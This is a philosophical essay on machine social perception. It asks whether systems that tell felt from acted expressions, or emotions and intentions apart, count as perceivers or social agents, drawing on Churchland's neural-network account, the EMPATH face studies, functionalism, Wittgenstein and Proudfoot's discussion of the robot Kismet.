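# Social perception in machines: whether telling emotions and intentions apart makes a system a social agent

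## What social perception is and why a machine might have it

Social perception means picking up what other people feel, intend or are like from their faces, voices and movements. A host at a dinner party can usually tell whether a laughing guest is happy or only acting happy. When a stranger comes to the door, the host forms a view on whether the visitor is friendly or hostile before either of them has said much. Psychologists and philosophers have long argued about how people do this. AI systems now take in video and sound as well as text, so researchers can give machines the same tasks and compare their answers with those of people. A machine that does well might seem to perceive people as we do, and even to belong in social life as more than a tool.

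The host works from cues, which are observable features that carry information about a person's state, such as the speed of a smile or a tone of voice. Social discrimination is responding differently to different emotions or intentions on the basis of cues, whether the response is a word, a step back from the door or a label on a screen. It can depend heavily on a single cue. *The Social Brain* (Adolphs, 2009) describes a patient who had trouble recognising fear in faces after damage to both amygdalae, structures deep in the brain that help direct attention to what matters. She hardly looked at people's eyes. When the experimenters told her to look there, her recognition of fear recovered remarkably.

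Most people could not say which cues they use to recognise emotions. McNeill, in *Expressions, Looks and Others' Minds*, points out that we can sometimes tell that only one of two people behaving in much the same way is angry, yet may be able to explain this only by saying there was "just something about her". We also make mistakes, as when a friend who is concentrating hard looks cross. Expressions do not always match feelings. A felt expression is produced by the emotion it shows, while an acted expression (experimenters call it "posed") is produced on purpose without that emotion. McNeill borrows from the philosopher Mitchell Green the idea of a signal, which is a cue that evolution or intention has designed to carry its information. A wasp's yellow and black stripes signal that it is noxious, and the harmless hoverfly benefits from having similar stripes only while there are enough wasps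 about. Polite laughter presumably depends on genuine laughter in the same way. A bulging vein in the forehead is a cue to anger but not a signal, because it was not designed to convey anger, and cues of that sort ought to be harder to fake.

There are four main accounts of how people tell what someone feels from what they see. On the inference account, which Adolphs follows, an observer starts with a face, much as with any other object, and infers emotions and intentions that can't be observed directly. Simulation theorists hold that we understand another person's state by producing a similar state in ourselves. Defenders of direct perception deny that the state is hidden. Krueger (2018) argues in *Direct Social Perception* that some emotions consist partly of their expression, so someone who sees the slumped shoulders sees part of the sadness. Interaction theorists hold that two people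 come to understand each other by responding to each other, and they give less weight to what happens in an onlooker's head.

### Two senses of "perception"

"Perception" can mean picking up information through the senses and using it. It can also mean consciously experiencing something, such as someone's smile. Some definitions of face perception take the word to imply consciousness and therefore exclude automated face recognition. Under these definitions, no result about a machine's accuracy could show that it perceives faces.

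Ordinary usage does not settle whether perception has to be conscious. In *Default Hypotheses in the Study of Perception*, Berger and Mylopoulos note that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines perception in terms of awareness, but that being aware of something may differ from consciously experiencing it. They also suggest that if a theorist sets strict enough requirements for perception, it may not matter much whether we call complex unconscious processing "perception".

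Researchers disagree about whether people ever perceive without consciousness, and some of the evidence concerns emotion. Studies cited in *Pulvinar Lesions Disrupt Fear-Related Implicit Visual Processing in Hemianopic Patients* found that patients with damage to the primary visual cortex can correctly guess the emotion on a face shown in the blind part of their visual field more often than expected by chance. Rajananda, Zhu and Peters (2020), in *Normal observers show no evidence for blindsight in facial emotion perception*, looked for the same ability in healthy people and did not find it. Their task was designed to remove response bias, the tendency to favour one answer whatever the evidence. This bias matters because someone who faintly sees a face may, out of caution, say there was nothing there.

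The philosophers Ian Phillips and Ned Block disagree about whether perception can be unconscious in *Debate on Unconscious Perception* (Phillips and Block, 2016). Block's favourite evidence comes from experiments in which a rapidly changing pattern shown to one eye keeps a picture shown to the other eye out of awareness for several seconds. Fearful faces reach awareness sooner than neutral or happy ones, which suggests to Block that the visual system registers the fear before the viewer is aware of the face. Phillips replies that fearful faces may simply be easier to see. In *Unconscious Perception Reconsidered*, he acknowledges that most theorists agree with Block at least that unconscious perception occurs, though he resists that trend.

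Phillips also borrows a standard from the philosopher Tyler Burge that is useful for thinking about machines. For Burge, perception has to represent the surroundings, and it has to belong to the individual, not merely to some part of its visual system. The typical sign that it belongs to the individual is that the information is available to guide what the individual as a whole does. Burge does not require consciousness for this. A doorbell camera that writes "hostile" to a file that nothing else in the system reads picks up information, but it would seem to fail Burge's test. A household robot comes closer to passing if its reading of a visitor governs whether it opens the door, speaks or calls its owner.

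Social perception, defined at the outset as picking up what people feel or intend, is perception in the sense of taking in information, so a machine could in principle have it. Whether the machine experiences anything is a separate question. Someone who reserves the word "perception" for conscious experience can accept every finding about what machines can tell apart and object only to the name.

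### The argument in steps

The case for counting such a machine as social runs as follows.

1. Reading people is discriminating their emotions and intentions from cues.
2. Engineers can build such discrimination into a machine, or a machine can learn it from examples.
3. So a machine can read people.
4. Reading people is what makes a mind social in the human way.
5. So we should treat a machine that reads people as a social agent.

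Different writers support different parts of this argument. The philosopher Paul Churchland (1998) provides the best-known kind of support for the first three steps. He treats recognising social situations as a skill that a network of neurons, real or artificial, acquires through training. But he also lists behavioural skills, so he requires more of a socially competent adult than step 4 does. The argument also needs a further premise to connect steps 1 to 4, which describe what machines and minds are like, to the conclusion in step 5, which is about how we should treat something.

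Defenders of direct perception reject step 1. Krueger quotes Wittgenstein's remark that we do not see facial contortions and then infer that someone feels joy or grief. Philosophers who follow Wittgenstein add that seeing a face as sad requires familiarity with human life. If they are right, a machine could sort faces correctly without seeing the sadness in any of them. Simulation theorists also reject step 1, because they think recognising a feeling requires having a similar feeling oneself. For them, step 3 would hold only for a machine with suitable states of its own. Interaction theorists think a mind is social through taking part in interactions, so they object to the picture of an onlooker in step 1 and to step 4.

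Someone who favours inference can accept the first three steps and still object to step 4. Adolphs reports an experiment in which a person pointed at a bowl of food with an elbow. Monkeys preferred that bowl when the person was holding something in both hands, and so had a reason to use an elbow, but showed no preference when the person's hands were free. The monkeys were telling a purposeful movement from a pointless one, which is a form of social discrimination. Yet Adolphs writes that researchers still doubt that abilities like this are enough to credit an animal with a concept of mind. If human social life depends on having that concept, step 4 requires too little.

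Step 2 is mainly a matter for experiment, but Step 5 has opponents whom no experiment of this kind would persuade. Strasser and Wilby discuss two of them in *The AI-Stance*. Donald Davidson held that nothing acts intentionally unless it has a connected web of beliefs and desires. John Searle held that mental states are biological, as digestion is. On either view, even if a machine could tell every hostile visitor from every friendly one, its part in the encounter would still be mere behaviour. Strasser and Wilby find both demands too strong, partly because Davidson's would also exclude infants, who plainly do things together with other people. They propose that some artificial systems have a minimal kind of agency, which places them somewhere between tools and people.

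### Performance, sameness and standing

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three questions: performance (how often a machine gets the answer right), sameness (whether it reaches the answer as people do), and standing (whether others should treat it as a social agent). Good performance does not settle the question of sameness, and neither of them settles the question of standing.

Measuring performance requires a ground truth, the label that an experiment counts as the correct answer about a person's state. For the laughing guest, there is no obvious record to check. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing whether judges could tell if two people had met before, a fact that can be checked against a record. It used 20-second clips of 96 pairs, half of them acquainted and half strangers. All the pairs played the same ice-breaker game so that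 the topic would not give the answer away. Panels of about 90 people and 26 AI models judged the pairs from a transcript, from the sound alone, or from video with sound.

On video with sound, the majority vote of the human raters was right 71.9% of the time and the best model 66.7%. With only 96 pairs, a gap of that size could easily be chance, but the sample is also too small to establish that the two are equal. The average individual rater, however, was right only 60.9% of the time, less often than the best model. Only three of the 26 models did reliably better than guessing in any of the three conditions.

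The human majority and the best model made different errors. The human majority recognised 70.2% of the acquainted pairs and 74.5% of the strangers. The best model recognised 91.7% of the strangers but only 41.7% of the acquainted pairs, because it was strongly biased towards answering "stranger". Girard and colleagues attribute the difference to bias, since by their statistical measure the model told the two groups apart about as well as the human majority did. The use of cues also differed, as adding the picture to the sound raised the human majority's score from 63.5% to 71.9% but left the best score by any model unchanged.

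Asking whether a machine's perception is "the same" as a person's is not much use without saying in what respect. Two systems are functionally similar if they do similar things with their inputs at a stated level, such as the answers they give, the errors they make, the cues they use or their internal organisation. The best model in this experiment was close to people in how many answers it got right, but further from them in its errors and apparently in its cues. A functionalist, who defines a mental state by its causal role whatever it is made of, would also want to know about the model's internal organisation, and the scores give little evidence about that.

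A social agent is something that others rightly treat as a participant in social life, and not only as a tool or an object. The word "rightly" is needed because people are readily polite to things. In *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*, Jackson and Williams (2021) recall earlier work in which people applied norms of politeness to computers while knowing that computers have no feelings. They found the terms "social agent" and "social agency" in at least 45 papers from a single robotics conference between 2011 and 2020, often with no definition. They define a social agent as an interactive, autonomous and adaptable system that can threaten or affirm someone's "face", roughly the person's public self-image. This definition does not require inner states, and it does not seem to require reading emotions either. A robot that adapts to its surroundings and insults people might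 qualify without being able to read a single expression.

That reveals an ambiguity in step 4, which the difference between necessary and sufficient conditions helps to clear up. A condition is necessary for being a social agent if nothing can be one without meeting it, and sufficient if anything that meets it is one. For instance, AbuMusab argues in *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents* that being able to hold a conversation is sufficient, which leaves room for infants and animals to be social agents on other grounds.

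The claim that reading people is "what makes" a mind social could mean that it is necessary, sufficient, or both. Necessity looks doubtful, at least for any particular discrimination, because Adolphs's patient was bad at recognising fear but still took part in social life. The argument can survive that, since step 5 needs only sufficiency. The doorbell camera is a harder case for it. Even if the camera sorted hostile visitors from friendly ones without a mistake, few people would call it a participant in social life if all it did was light a red or green lamp. A defender of the argument can answer that the camera makes one narrow distinction, while the host makes hundreds and adjusts them to the occasion, and that a machine with the host's full range would be a different matter. The defender then has to say how much range is enough, and why adding more distinctions would turn a detector into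 a participant if it still only lit a lamp.

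## The view that reading people is a skill a network can learn

The dinner-party host learned to make those distinctions over years of dealing with people, and would struggle to write many of them down. Paul Churchland bases his account of social knowledge on this kind of practice. He thinks people read one another through trained skills of recognition rather than by applying rules, and that the brain holds these skills in the strengths of the connections between its neurons. Training also changes the strengths of connections in artificial neural networks, so if Churchland is right about people, a machine could acquire at least some of the same skills in much the same way.

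Churchland, in *Rules* (2015), gives several reasons for doubting that social skill depends on following rules. Wolves and chimpanzees live in complex social orders but have no language in which to state rules. A basketball player who memorised 10,000 rules could not pick out the right one in time. Churchland also recalls a relative, Aunt Betty, who lost all use of language after a stroke but still comforted tearful children and shared out pastries fairly. One family's memories of one patient are weak evidence, and he reports no tests of how much language she still understood.

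The speed of recognition provides a better argument. People recognise an emotion within a few tenths of a second, and by Churchland's figures no cyclic process in the brain repeats more than about 100 times a second. That leaves time for a few dozen steps in sequence, far too few to search a library of rules, so the brain must do most of its work in parallel. This is evidence that the brain does not consult rules one at a time, as a conventional computer program does, but it does not show that nobody could state the skill as rules. Wittgenstein also held that people can judge expressions on evidence they cannot set out as rules, though his followers draw conclusions much less favourable to machines.

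### How a network sorts faces

To show what could replace rules, Churchland describes an imaginary network that reads emotions from pictures of faces. It has 4,096 input cells, each of which registers the brightness of one spot in the picture. These feed a middle layer of 80 cells, which feeds five output cells, one each for emotions such as happiness, sadness, anger, fear and boredom. Every input cell connects to every middle cell, which makes 327,680 connections, and another 400 link the middle layer to the outputs.

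Each connection has a weight, a number that strengthens or weakens the signal passing through it. A middle cell adds up the weighted signals it receives, and the total determines how active it becomes. The output cells respond to the middle layer in the same way, and the most active one is the network's answer. The network discards most of the information in the picture, including whose face it is. This is useful because it leaves the information about emotion.

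Researchers call the middle layer "hidden" because it is neither the picture nor the answer. If it had only two cells, we could plot its response to any face as a point on a sheet of paper, with one axis for each cell's activity. With 80 cells, each response is a point in a space of 80 dimensions. We can't draw that space, but we can still calculate the distance between two points in it.

Before training, the positions of the faces in this activation space have little to do with emotion. During training, the network gives an answer for each face, and a separate program compares it with the correct label. The program then changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds, happy faces produce points that lie close together and far from those of angry faces, so the space is divided into regions. *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience* (Bickle,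 Mandik and Landreth, 2019) illustrates Churchland's idea that the centre of each region is the prototype of a concept. A prototype need not match any actual face. The Philosophers' Magazine describes Churchland's prototypical face as an average of the faces someone has seen, with a nose neither big nor small.

A new face produces a point in the space, and the network treats the face as a case of the nearest prototype. Churchland calls this assimilation and thinks it also explains how people misread situations. In his example, a schoolchild sees Johnny trying to sneak a banana out of the lunch bag next to Michael, takes this for theft and tells Johnny off. But perhaps Michael had stolen the banana earlier and Johnny was only taking it back. In that case, the child has assimilated the scene to the wrong prototype, and so has the wrong expectations about who will be upset and what would put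 things right. Further evidence may eventually push the child's brain activity into a different region, and the child suddenly sees the scene differently.

### Two cues and a skilled actor

The same geometry works with two cues. Suppose that a system scores every smile from 0 to 1 on how much the skin crinkles around the eyes, and from 0 to 1 on how abruptly the smile begins. With invented numbers, let the prototype of a felt smile lie at (0.8, 0.3), with a lot of crinkling and a gentle start, and the prototype of an acted smile at (0.3, 0.8). A new smile comes in at (0.6, 0.4). Its distances from the two prototypes are:

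- from the felt prototype, √((0.8 − 0.6)² + (0.3 − 0.4)²) = √0.05, or about 0.22
- from the acted prototype, √((0.3 − 0.6)² + (0.8 − 0.4)²) = √0.25, or 0.50

The system therefore classes the smile as felt. The two prototypes are mirror images, so the boundary between the regions is the diagonal where the two scores are equal. Any smile that scores higher for crinkling than for abruptness falls on the felt side.

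A network can learn this boundary without storing the prototypes or measuring distances. It multiplies the crinkling score by one weight and the abruptness score by another, adds the results, and answers "felt" if the total is above zero and "acted" otherwise. Both weights start at zero. When the network wrongly answers "acted", a simple training rule adds each of the smile's scores to the matching weight, and when it wrongly answers "felt", the rule subtracts them.

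The first training example is a felt smile at (0.8, 0.3). The total is zero, so the network wrongly classifies it as acted, and the weights become 0.8 and 0.3. The second is an acted smile at (0.3, 0.8). The total is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48, so the network wrongly classifies it as felt, and the weights become 0.5 and −0.5. With these weights the felt smile gives 0.25 and the acted smile −0.25, both correct, and the boundary lies on the diagonal. After two corrections, the network compares crinkling with abruptness, although nobody programmed it to.

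Weights can hold knowledge in this sense. An opponent might object that the two weights are simply a rule that is easy to state, and for two cues that seems right. Churchland's claim is more plausible for a network with 327,680 connections, where stating the "rule" in full would mean little more than listing the weights.

If a skilled actor produces a smile at (0.75, 0.35), the system classes it as felt, because it lies 0.07 from the felt prototype and 0.64 from the acted one. The actor's smile is closer to the felt prototype than the smile at (0.6, 0.4), which may have been sincere. The system tracks cues, which are a guide to feeling only as long as the two occur together. A third cue, such as how quickly the smile fades, would help only if the actor failed to imitate it too.

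Good actors fool people too, so this mistake does not show that the system works differently from people. But the host can discover the mistake later, by noticing that the guest's face falls as soon as everyone looks away or by hearing the next day that the guest had just lost a job. The two-cue system has no further evidence with which to revise its answer.

### What EMPATH learned

Churchland's imaginary network has a real counterpart from his own university. In *EMPATH* (1991), Cottrell and Metcalfe photographed 20 psychology students with eight expressions each. They reduced each of the 160 pictures to 64 by 64 points, which gave 4,096 inputs, the same number as in Churchland's example. They also lined up the eyes and mouths, and evened out the brightness so that the network could not rely on differences in lighting.

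Cottrell and Metcalfe first trained a network without labels to reproduce each picture through a layer of only 40 hidden units, which forced it to find regularities in the faces. They then passed the activity of these units to further networks, which they trained with labels to identify the person, the person's sex and the emotion. The emotion network had 20 hidden units of its own.

The system identified the person in 99% of the training pictures and the sex in all of them. It had more trouble with emotions. Early in training, it was much better at positive states than at negative ones, and later training improved some categories but worsened others. Cottrell and Metcalfe also tested it on 40 pictures of five new people. It again did best on the positive emotions, but its results got worse with more training, which suggests it was learning peculiarities of the original 20 students.

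The students in these photographs were acting. The researchers gave them adjectives such as "astonished", "pleased", "bored" and "angry" and asked them to feign the matching states. They acted astonishment and delight with enthusiasm but did not show misery, boredom or sleepiness very clearly, so the network's trouble with negative emotions may be due as much to their acting as to the network. The labels recorded the emotion the researchers had asked for, so the data would not have shown whether a student pretending to be bored really was bored. EMPATH learned to distinguish between acted expressions, which is social discrimination of a kind, but it never had to distinguish them from felt ones.

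Ten people judged some of the same pictures, answering yes or no to whether each was a good example of each adjective. They often accepted neighbouring emotions. For example, they called five pleased faces good examples of "delighted" 45 times out of 50. The networks followed the general pattern but also made mistakes that people did not, such as accepting delighted faces as angry. Cottrell and Metcalfe thought they might have caused some of these mistakes by setting the networks to output yes as often as the people did.

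A later version by Dailey, Cottrell and colleagues, described in their own *EMPATH* (2002), did much better. They used photographs of 14 actors showing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust. The network detected edges in each picture, compressed the result to 50 numbers, and then chose among the six emotions. It was right 90.0% of the time on actors who were not in its training pictures, and people were right 91.6% of the time on the same photographs. Both did best on happiness. They differed much more on fear than they did overall, with the network recognising it 67.2% of the time and people 87.7%.

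The "right" label was the emotion that most observers had chosen, and the collection included only photographs on which at least 70% of observers agreed. The figure for people therefore measures how often observers agreed with one another, and the figure for the network measures how often it agreed with the majority. Neither figure shows whether an actor felt fear. Later classifiers for genuine smiles and genuine pain are a more direct test of that.

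### Whether the network only echoes its labels

The fact that people supplied the labels doesn't show that such a network only repeats human opinions. Children also learn to read faces from correction, and we don't say that as adults they merely repeat their parents' opinions. A parent explains that Grandma is tired, not cross, and the child gradually gets better at telling the difference. According to Churchland, infants under a year old can distinguish happiness from sadness but little else. Schoolchildren notice subtler states such as frustration or evasion, though probably only in children like themselves, and adults notice them in almost anyone.

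The networks also learned things that their labels did not contain. If 90% of observers called a face happy and 10% called it surprised, Dailey and colleagues trained their network as though everyone had said "happy", so it had no information about which expressions people confuse. Even so, the emotions that were hardest for the network tended to be hardest for people too. The researchers also blended pairs of expressions in small steps, for example from happiness to surprise. The network's answers switched abruptly from one emotion to the other, as people's do, and across all the blends they correlated with people's answers at r = 0.94.

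People find it easier to tell two blended faces apart when the faces lie near the boundary between two emotions. In the same experiments, the layer of the model that best predicted people's performance on this task was the one that compressed the pictures, which Dailey and colleagues had set up without any emotion labels. This is surprising because psychologists usually explain the effect by saying that learning the categories changes how things look. Some of the boundaries may be in the faces themselves, perhaps because each expression puts certain groups of muscles in an extreme position.

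The objection is stronger when it concerns the basis for correction. A child who mistakes a hostile boy for a playful one may be scolded by a teacher or shoved by the boy. The shove is evidence about the boy, whatever the teacher thinks. A network that learns only from majority labels has no such evidence. If an actor fools most observers, their mistake becomes the label, and training penalizes the network for reading the actor correctly. Researchers could avoid this by taking labels from what people went on to do, so the weakness is in the training data and not in networks in general.

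### From the same job to the same capacity

Suppose a network sorts faces as well as a person does. To conclude that it has the person's capacity to recognise emotions, we need a premise about what having a capacity involves, and functionalism can supply one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines it as the doctrine that something is a mental state of a particular type because of the role it plays in the system it belongs to, not because of its internal constitution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) gives the example of memory. If the essential function of memory is to store information for later use, then anything with this function in a suitable system is a memory, much as anything that traps or kills mice is a mousetrap.

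Applied to faces, the reasoning is that recognising anger consists in having a state with a certain role, and that a trained network can have such a state and so can recognise anger. On this view, it makes no difference that the network is made of silicon rather than neurons.

How much this proves depends on how we describe the role. If the role is to produce the right word for a face, the later EMPATH comes close to filling it. The mousetrap comparison encourages this narrow description, because a mousetrap only has to produce a result. Functionalists usually require more. *Functionalism and the argument from conceivability* describes mental states as defined by their relations to sensory stimulation, to behaviour and to other internal states, including what would happen in circumstances that do not arise. In EMPATH, activity in the output for anger leads to nothing else. A host who recognises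 that a guest is angry, by contrast, expects a raised voice, remembers last year's quarrel and changes the subject, and would have done none of this on realising that the guest was joking.

Functionalism supports the claim of "same capacity" only for the part of the job that the machine actually does. Some philosophers doubt that it supports even that when we know only the machine's answers. The best-known reason for this doubt is Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in a stored list. A functionalist can answer that the role includes the internal states between input and output, and that a machine with only a list between them lacks the right states.

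Functionalists cannot rely on Churchland for support. In *Functionalism at Forty*, Churchland (2007) asks whether functionalism ever deserved its dominant position in the philosophy of mind. His own case depends more on brains and artificial networks working in a similar way, by passing patterns of activity through trained connections, than on their doing the same job. That similarity gives him a reason to expect the same capacity in both, but it also makes his case depend on how closely artificial networks resemble brains.

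Today's networks differ a good deal from the ones Churchland wrote about. Matthew Brown, a philosopher whose dissertation Churchland supervised, argues in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that the account still fits them. The transformers behind current language models are less like brains than some older designs, but they still have layers of units with weighted connections, and Brown thinks they still form maps of similarities and differences. A model that learns from text would map the patterns in language and, indirectly, something of the world. By his account, Churchland's framework applies well to artificial networks whether or not they are good models of the brain. That makes it useful for describing machines, but its fit does not show that a network reads faces as we do, because it could also fit a network that worked quite differently from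 a brain.

According to The Philosophers' Magazine, Churchland also concludes from networks of this kind that recognising faces does not require consciousness, since a face-recognition system from Cottrell's group was almost always right and had no consciousness. This seems right if "recognising" means giving the correct answer. But it does not follow that people recognise faces without experiencing anything, just as a calculator does not show that people do sums without thinking. Thomas Nagel objects that physical descriptions leave out what an experience is like for the person who has it. Churchland replies that nobody else knows a person's brain states in the same way because each person has private causal connections to their own, and that this does not make those states anything more than physical.

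### Recognising and responding

Churchland accepts that someone who could name every emotion in the room might still be bad at dealing with people. He says that reading emotions is only part of what people learn to perceive, since they also learn to judge what others want, what they believe and what information they have. People also learn how to act with others, including how to win and keep trust, cooperate, anticipate and prevent trouble, and apologise for their mistakes.

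In his view these abilities depend on the same kind of machinery. One set of trained connections turns what a person sees into an interpretation, and further sets turn the interpretation into muscle movements. The child who sees the banana disappear can scold Johnny, quietly give the banana back or tell the teacher, and chooses partly by how big and mean Johnny is. If this is right, engineers who want a machine to respond well to people need to do more of the same sort of work, though perhaps a great deal more.

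Churchland's own standard also implies that EMPATH understands little about the expressions it classifies. He says that understanding something requires not just representing it in perception but assimilating it to a prototype, which in his full sense includes information about how such situations usually develop and how one can influence them. EMPATH has regions for its emotions, but the region for anger includes no information about what angry people do or how to calm them down.

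Churchland also estimates how many prototypes a brain could hold. His example network uses 327,680 connections for five emotions, and at that rate a brain with 100 trillion connections would have room for about 1.5 billion categories. He calls this a theoretical upper limit, but even as a limit it is shaky, because the ratio comes from a network he made up for illustration. A billion categories also would not give the doorbell camera the skills of response that he lists. His account therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that machines could learn to read people than to the claim that reading people is what makes a mind social.

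## The view that seeing an expression takes familiarity with human life

Churchland and Ludwig Wittgenstein agree that people read one another without consulting rules, but they draw different conclusions. Wittgenstein, who wrote *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), connected the skill with long experience of living among people, and some of his followers doubt that a machine could have anything equivalent.

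### Expert judgement and imponderable evidence

Near the end of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein says there is such a thing as expert judgement about whether an expression of feeling is genuine. Some people judge better than others, and those who know people better generally make more correct predictions. *Wittgenstein on the Constitutive Uncertainty of the Mental* (Sorgiovanni, 2020) explains that Wittgenstein thought people learn this from experience and not from a course of study, though someone who knows more may give them a tip now and then. There are rules, but they don't form a system, and only experienced people can apply them correctly.

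One rule of thumb is that a rushed apology is usually not sincere. But the person apologising may be nervous or in a hurry. Even if we added these exceptions to the rule, someone could always think of another case that it gets wrong. Sorgiovanni compares the experienced judge of people to an art critic, who starts with rules of thumb about brushwork and colour. After looking at many paintings, the critic can recognise an artist's work on sight and tell when the rules would mislead.

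Wittgenstein says that such judgements rest on "imponderable evidence", which includes "subtleties of glance, of gesture, of tone". Someone may be able to tell a genuine loving look from a pretended one but be unable to describe the difference or convince a person who disagrees. People can settle a disagreement about the answer to a multiplication, but they may never settle one about whether a man is exaggerating his pain, even if nobody is being careless or irrational.

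Monk (1999), in *Wittgenstein's forgotten lesson*, concludes that the understanding of people "can never be a science", because science aims at general statements and the evidence we use to understand people does not lend itself to them. Hacker's claim, in *Wittgenstein and the Autonomy of Humanistic Understanding*, is broader and more careful. He reads Wittgenstein as defending the study of people as social and historical beings against misuse of the methods of natural science, but accepts that some uses of them are legitimate.

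A trained network does not need general statements either. It learns from examples and corrections, which is closer to Wittgenstein's experience and tips than to a course of study. Wittgenstein also remarks, in a passage Monk quotes, that a very talented painter might be able to show the genuine and the pretended look in pictures. If so, the difference is visible and a camera can record it, even if nobody can put it into words. So the lack of general rules is no reason to think a machine could not use imponderable evidence. Monk could still be right about science, since a network that recognised loving looks would not be a theory of them, and its engineers might understand love no better than before.

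Wittgenstein's remarks cause more difficulty for the labels that researchers use to train and test machines. On Sorgiovanni's reading, we might have all the possible evidence and still be unsure whether someone is irritated or excited, and in some cases there may be no fact to discover. For example, someone might ask whether a patient who groans under anaesthetic is in pain. A network trained to answer "pain" or "no pain" will give one of those answers. It could instead give a probability of 50%, but we would normally take that to mean that one of the answers is correct. In less extreme cases, researchers can check whether a machine's predictions about people come true, which is Wittgenstein's own mark of a good judge.

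Monk also has a reason for excluding computers that is unrelated to rules. He says understanding a sentence requires taking part in the communal life it belongs to, and that computers "are not, and cannot be" participants. His essay offers little argument for "cannot". Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who works on Wittgenstein and AI, says much more about what a machine would be missing.

### Kismet's smile

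The main example in Proudfoot's *Can a Robot Smile?* (2013) is Kismet, a robot that Cynthia Breazeal built to interact with people. Kismet had a childlike, caricatured face and could make faces resembling anger, fear, happiness, sadness and several other states. It displayed happiness when someone came face to face with it and sadness when someone took away a toy. People responded readily to these displays. When one man put his face very close to Kismet's, the robot drew back with a display of annoyance, and he rolled his chair about three feet further away and apologised.

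Breazeal usually put Kismet's "emotions" in quotation marks, but she did not use them when she wrote that it smiled. Proudfoot thinks this confuses two senses of "smile". Anatomical smiling depends only on the shape of the face. An emoticon smiles in this sense, and so does a patient who smiles into a mirror at an orthodontist's request. Embedded smiling is a gesture with the meaning that smiles have in human life. Proudfoot argues that Kismet smiles only in the anatomical sense.

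Part of Proudfoot's reason is that a smile belongs to what Wittgenstein calls a normal play of expressions. He imagined a face with just five positions that snapped from one to the next, and doubted whether its fixed smile would really be a smile. Human expressions shift gradually and irregularly. The robot Kismet moved smoothly from one face to another, but its expressions lacked the normal human range and irregularity. Proudfoot allows that better engineering might solve this problem.

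Proudfoot thinks that engineering a better face would not be enough, because a smile also needs a setting. Wittgenstein describes a picture of a smiling face. We can take the smile as kind if we imagine the person looking at a child at play, or the same picture as malicious if we imagine the person watching an enemy suffer. Proudfoot argues that the robot Kismet's smile is not friendly, kindly or malicious, because Kismet does none of the other things that would make it so. She does not think a feeling is what is missing, since an insincere smile is still a smile.

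A newborn baby does not do those things either, so this account seems to imply that babies don't smile. Proudfoot acknowledges the conflict with the standard view that social smiling begins at about two months. She qualifies the account by suggesting that infants may have primitive emotions with primitive expressions, and notes that a baby's smile fits into many more situations than Kismet's did. That is reasonable, but it makes embedded smiling a matter of degree, and a later robot could come closer to it than Kismet.

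### Matching "hesitant" without seeing hesitancy

Proudfoot then applies the idea of a setting to recognising expressions. For Wittgenstein, seeing an expression is a case of seeing an aspect, as when we suddenly notice that one face resembles another and see it differently, although it has not changed. To see a smile, we need concepts such as friendliness, as well as concepts of mouths and cheeks, and what Wittgenstein calls a "general acquaintance with human behaviour". Someone who could not see such aspects would be aspect-blind, and might draw a smiling face accurately without recognising the smile. Wittgenstein compares this condition to lacking a musical ear.

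An aspect-blind person might still do well on tests. Wittgenstein imagines people who look at a photograph of a face as we look at a map, from which we can learn about a landscape even though the map doesn't look like one. They might lack the concept "hesitant" but have another that applies wherever "hesitant" does. Two concepts are co-extensive if they apply to exactly the same things. The usual example is "animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys". Even if every animal with one has the other, the concepts are different because they refer to different organs.

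Suppose a woman who reads faces in this way has learned, after many corrections, that people call a face hesitant when the lips part silently and the eyes flick away and back. She calls this "pattern H". When researchers show her photographs, she says "H" wherever other people say "hesitant", so she gets full marks. But she has noticed only a pattern of movement. When a guest hesitates over a second helping, an ordinary host sees someone who half wants it, and knows that a little encouragement might help and that too much would be embarrassing.

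This is the strongest argument that a machine could discriminate as we do without perceiving as we do. It applies well to early face-reading networks. In the later EMPATH, for example, the category "happy" was much like pattern H, a summary of the visual features that go with the word. Proudfoot says much the same about the robots of Kismet's generation, including one whose makers said it would return smiles. She compares them to a pianola, which "reads" the holes in a paper roll and turns them into notes without understanding music.

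Wittgenstein held that an "inner process" needs outward criteria, so he cannot say that the difference between the woman and the host lies in a private experience. His criterion for whether people see an expression is how they respond to the face. He thought, for instance, that someone who did not recognise a smile as a smile would mimic it differently. Proudfoot suggests that psychologists could test whether some autistic people recognise expressions through co-extensive concepts, that is, by using different concepts that give the same answers.

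Voices would provide another test. Wittgenstein notes that we can hear sadness in a voice as well as see it in a face. A knock at the door or an email can also be hesitant, but pattern H does not apply to voices, knocks or emails. The woman would also respond differently to new information. If the guest explains that he was only trying not to sneeze, the host stops thinking that he hesitated, but his face still fits pattern H.

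The sneeze also shows that pattern H and "hesitant" did not cover the same cases after all, since the guest's face fitted one and not the other. The same problem arises with real faces. Butterfill (2015), in *Perceiving Expressions of Emotion*, cites evidence that the same arrangement of the face can express intense joy or intense anguish, depending on the body's posture. A concept based on the face alone could not match "joyful" in those cases. Wittgenstein suspected that nobody could construct a matching concept for some expressions. He thought no single model could explain tender playing in music, because there are countless ways to play the same piece tenderly.

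Matching people's judgements everywhere is therefore much harder than matching them on a test. Sorting a few hundred photographs into six categories may require only geometry. To do as well with sneezes, knocks and emails, the woman would have to learn what people hesitate about and what makes them stop, and her concept would become more and more like ours. A functionalist would welcome this, because her concept would take on more of the causal role that "hesitant" has for the host.

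The example of hearts and kidneys shows that correct answers alone cannot prove that two concepts are the same. But Wittgenstein's example does not show that any particular machine is in the woman's position. To find out, we would have to see what the machine does with its answer.

### Whether people see the emotion itself

The comparison with the host assumes that ordinary people see hesitancy rather than infer it. In an older book, Churchland wrote that we infer joy from smiles and laughter. Bäckström objects in *Wittgenstein and Skepticism About Expression*, drawing on two arguments by the philosopher Charles Taylor. First, we infer things from something plainer to us, as when we see running shoes sticking out of a friend's bag and may infer that she intends to go to the gym. We do not seem to recognize the joy in a smile that way. Second, we usually cannot describe the supposed starting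 point, because we can only say that the smile looked joyful and not how the mouth was turned.

Both arguments show that people are not aware of making an inference, but they might make one too quickly to notice. In any case, a trained network does not reason from stated premises either. If perceiving emotion directly just means recognising it without reasoning from such premises, EMPATH did that too.

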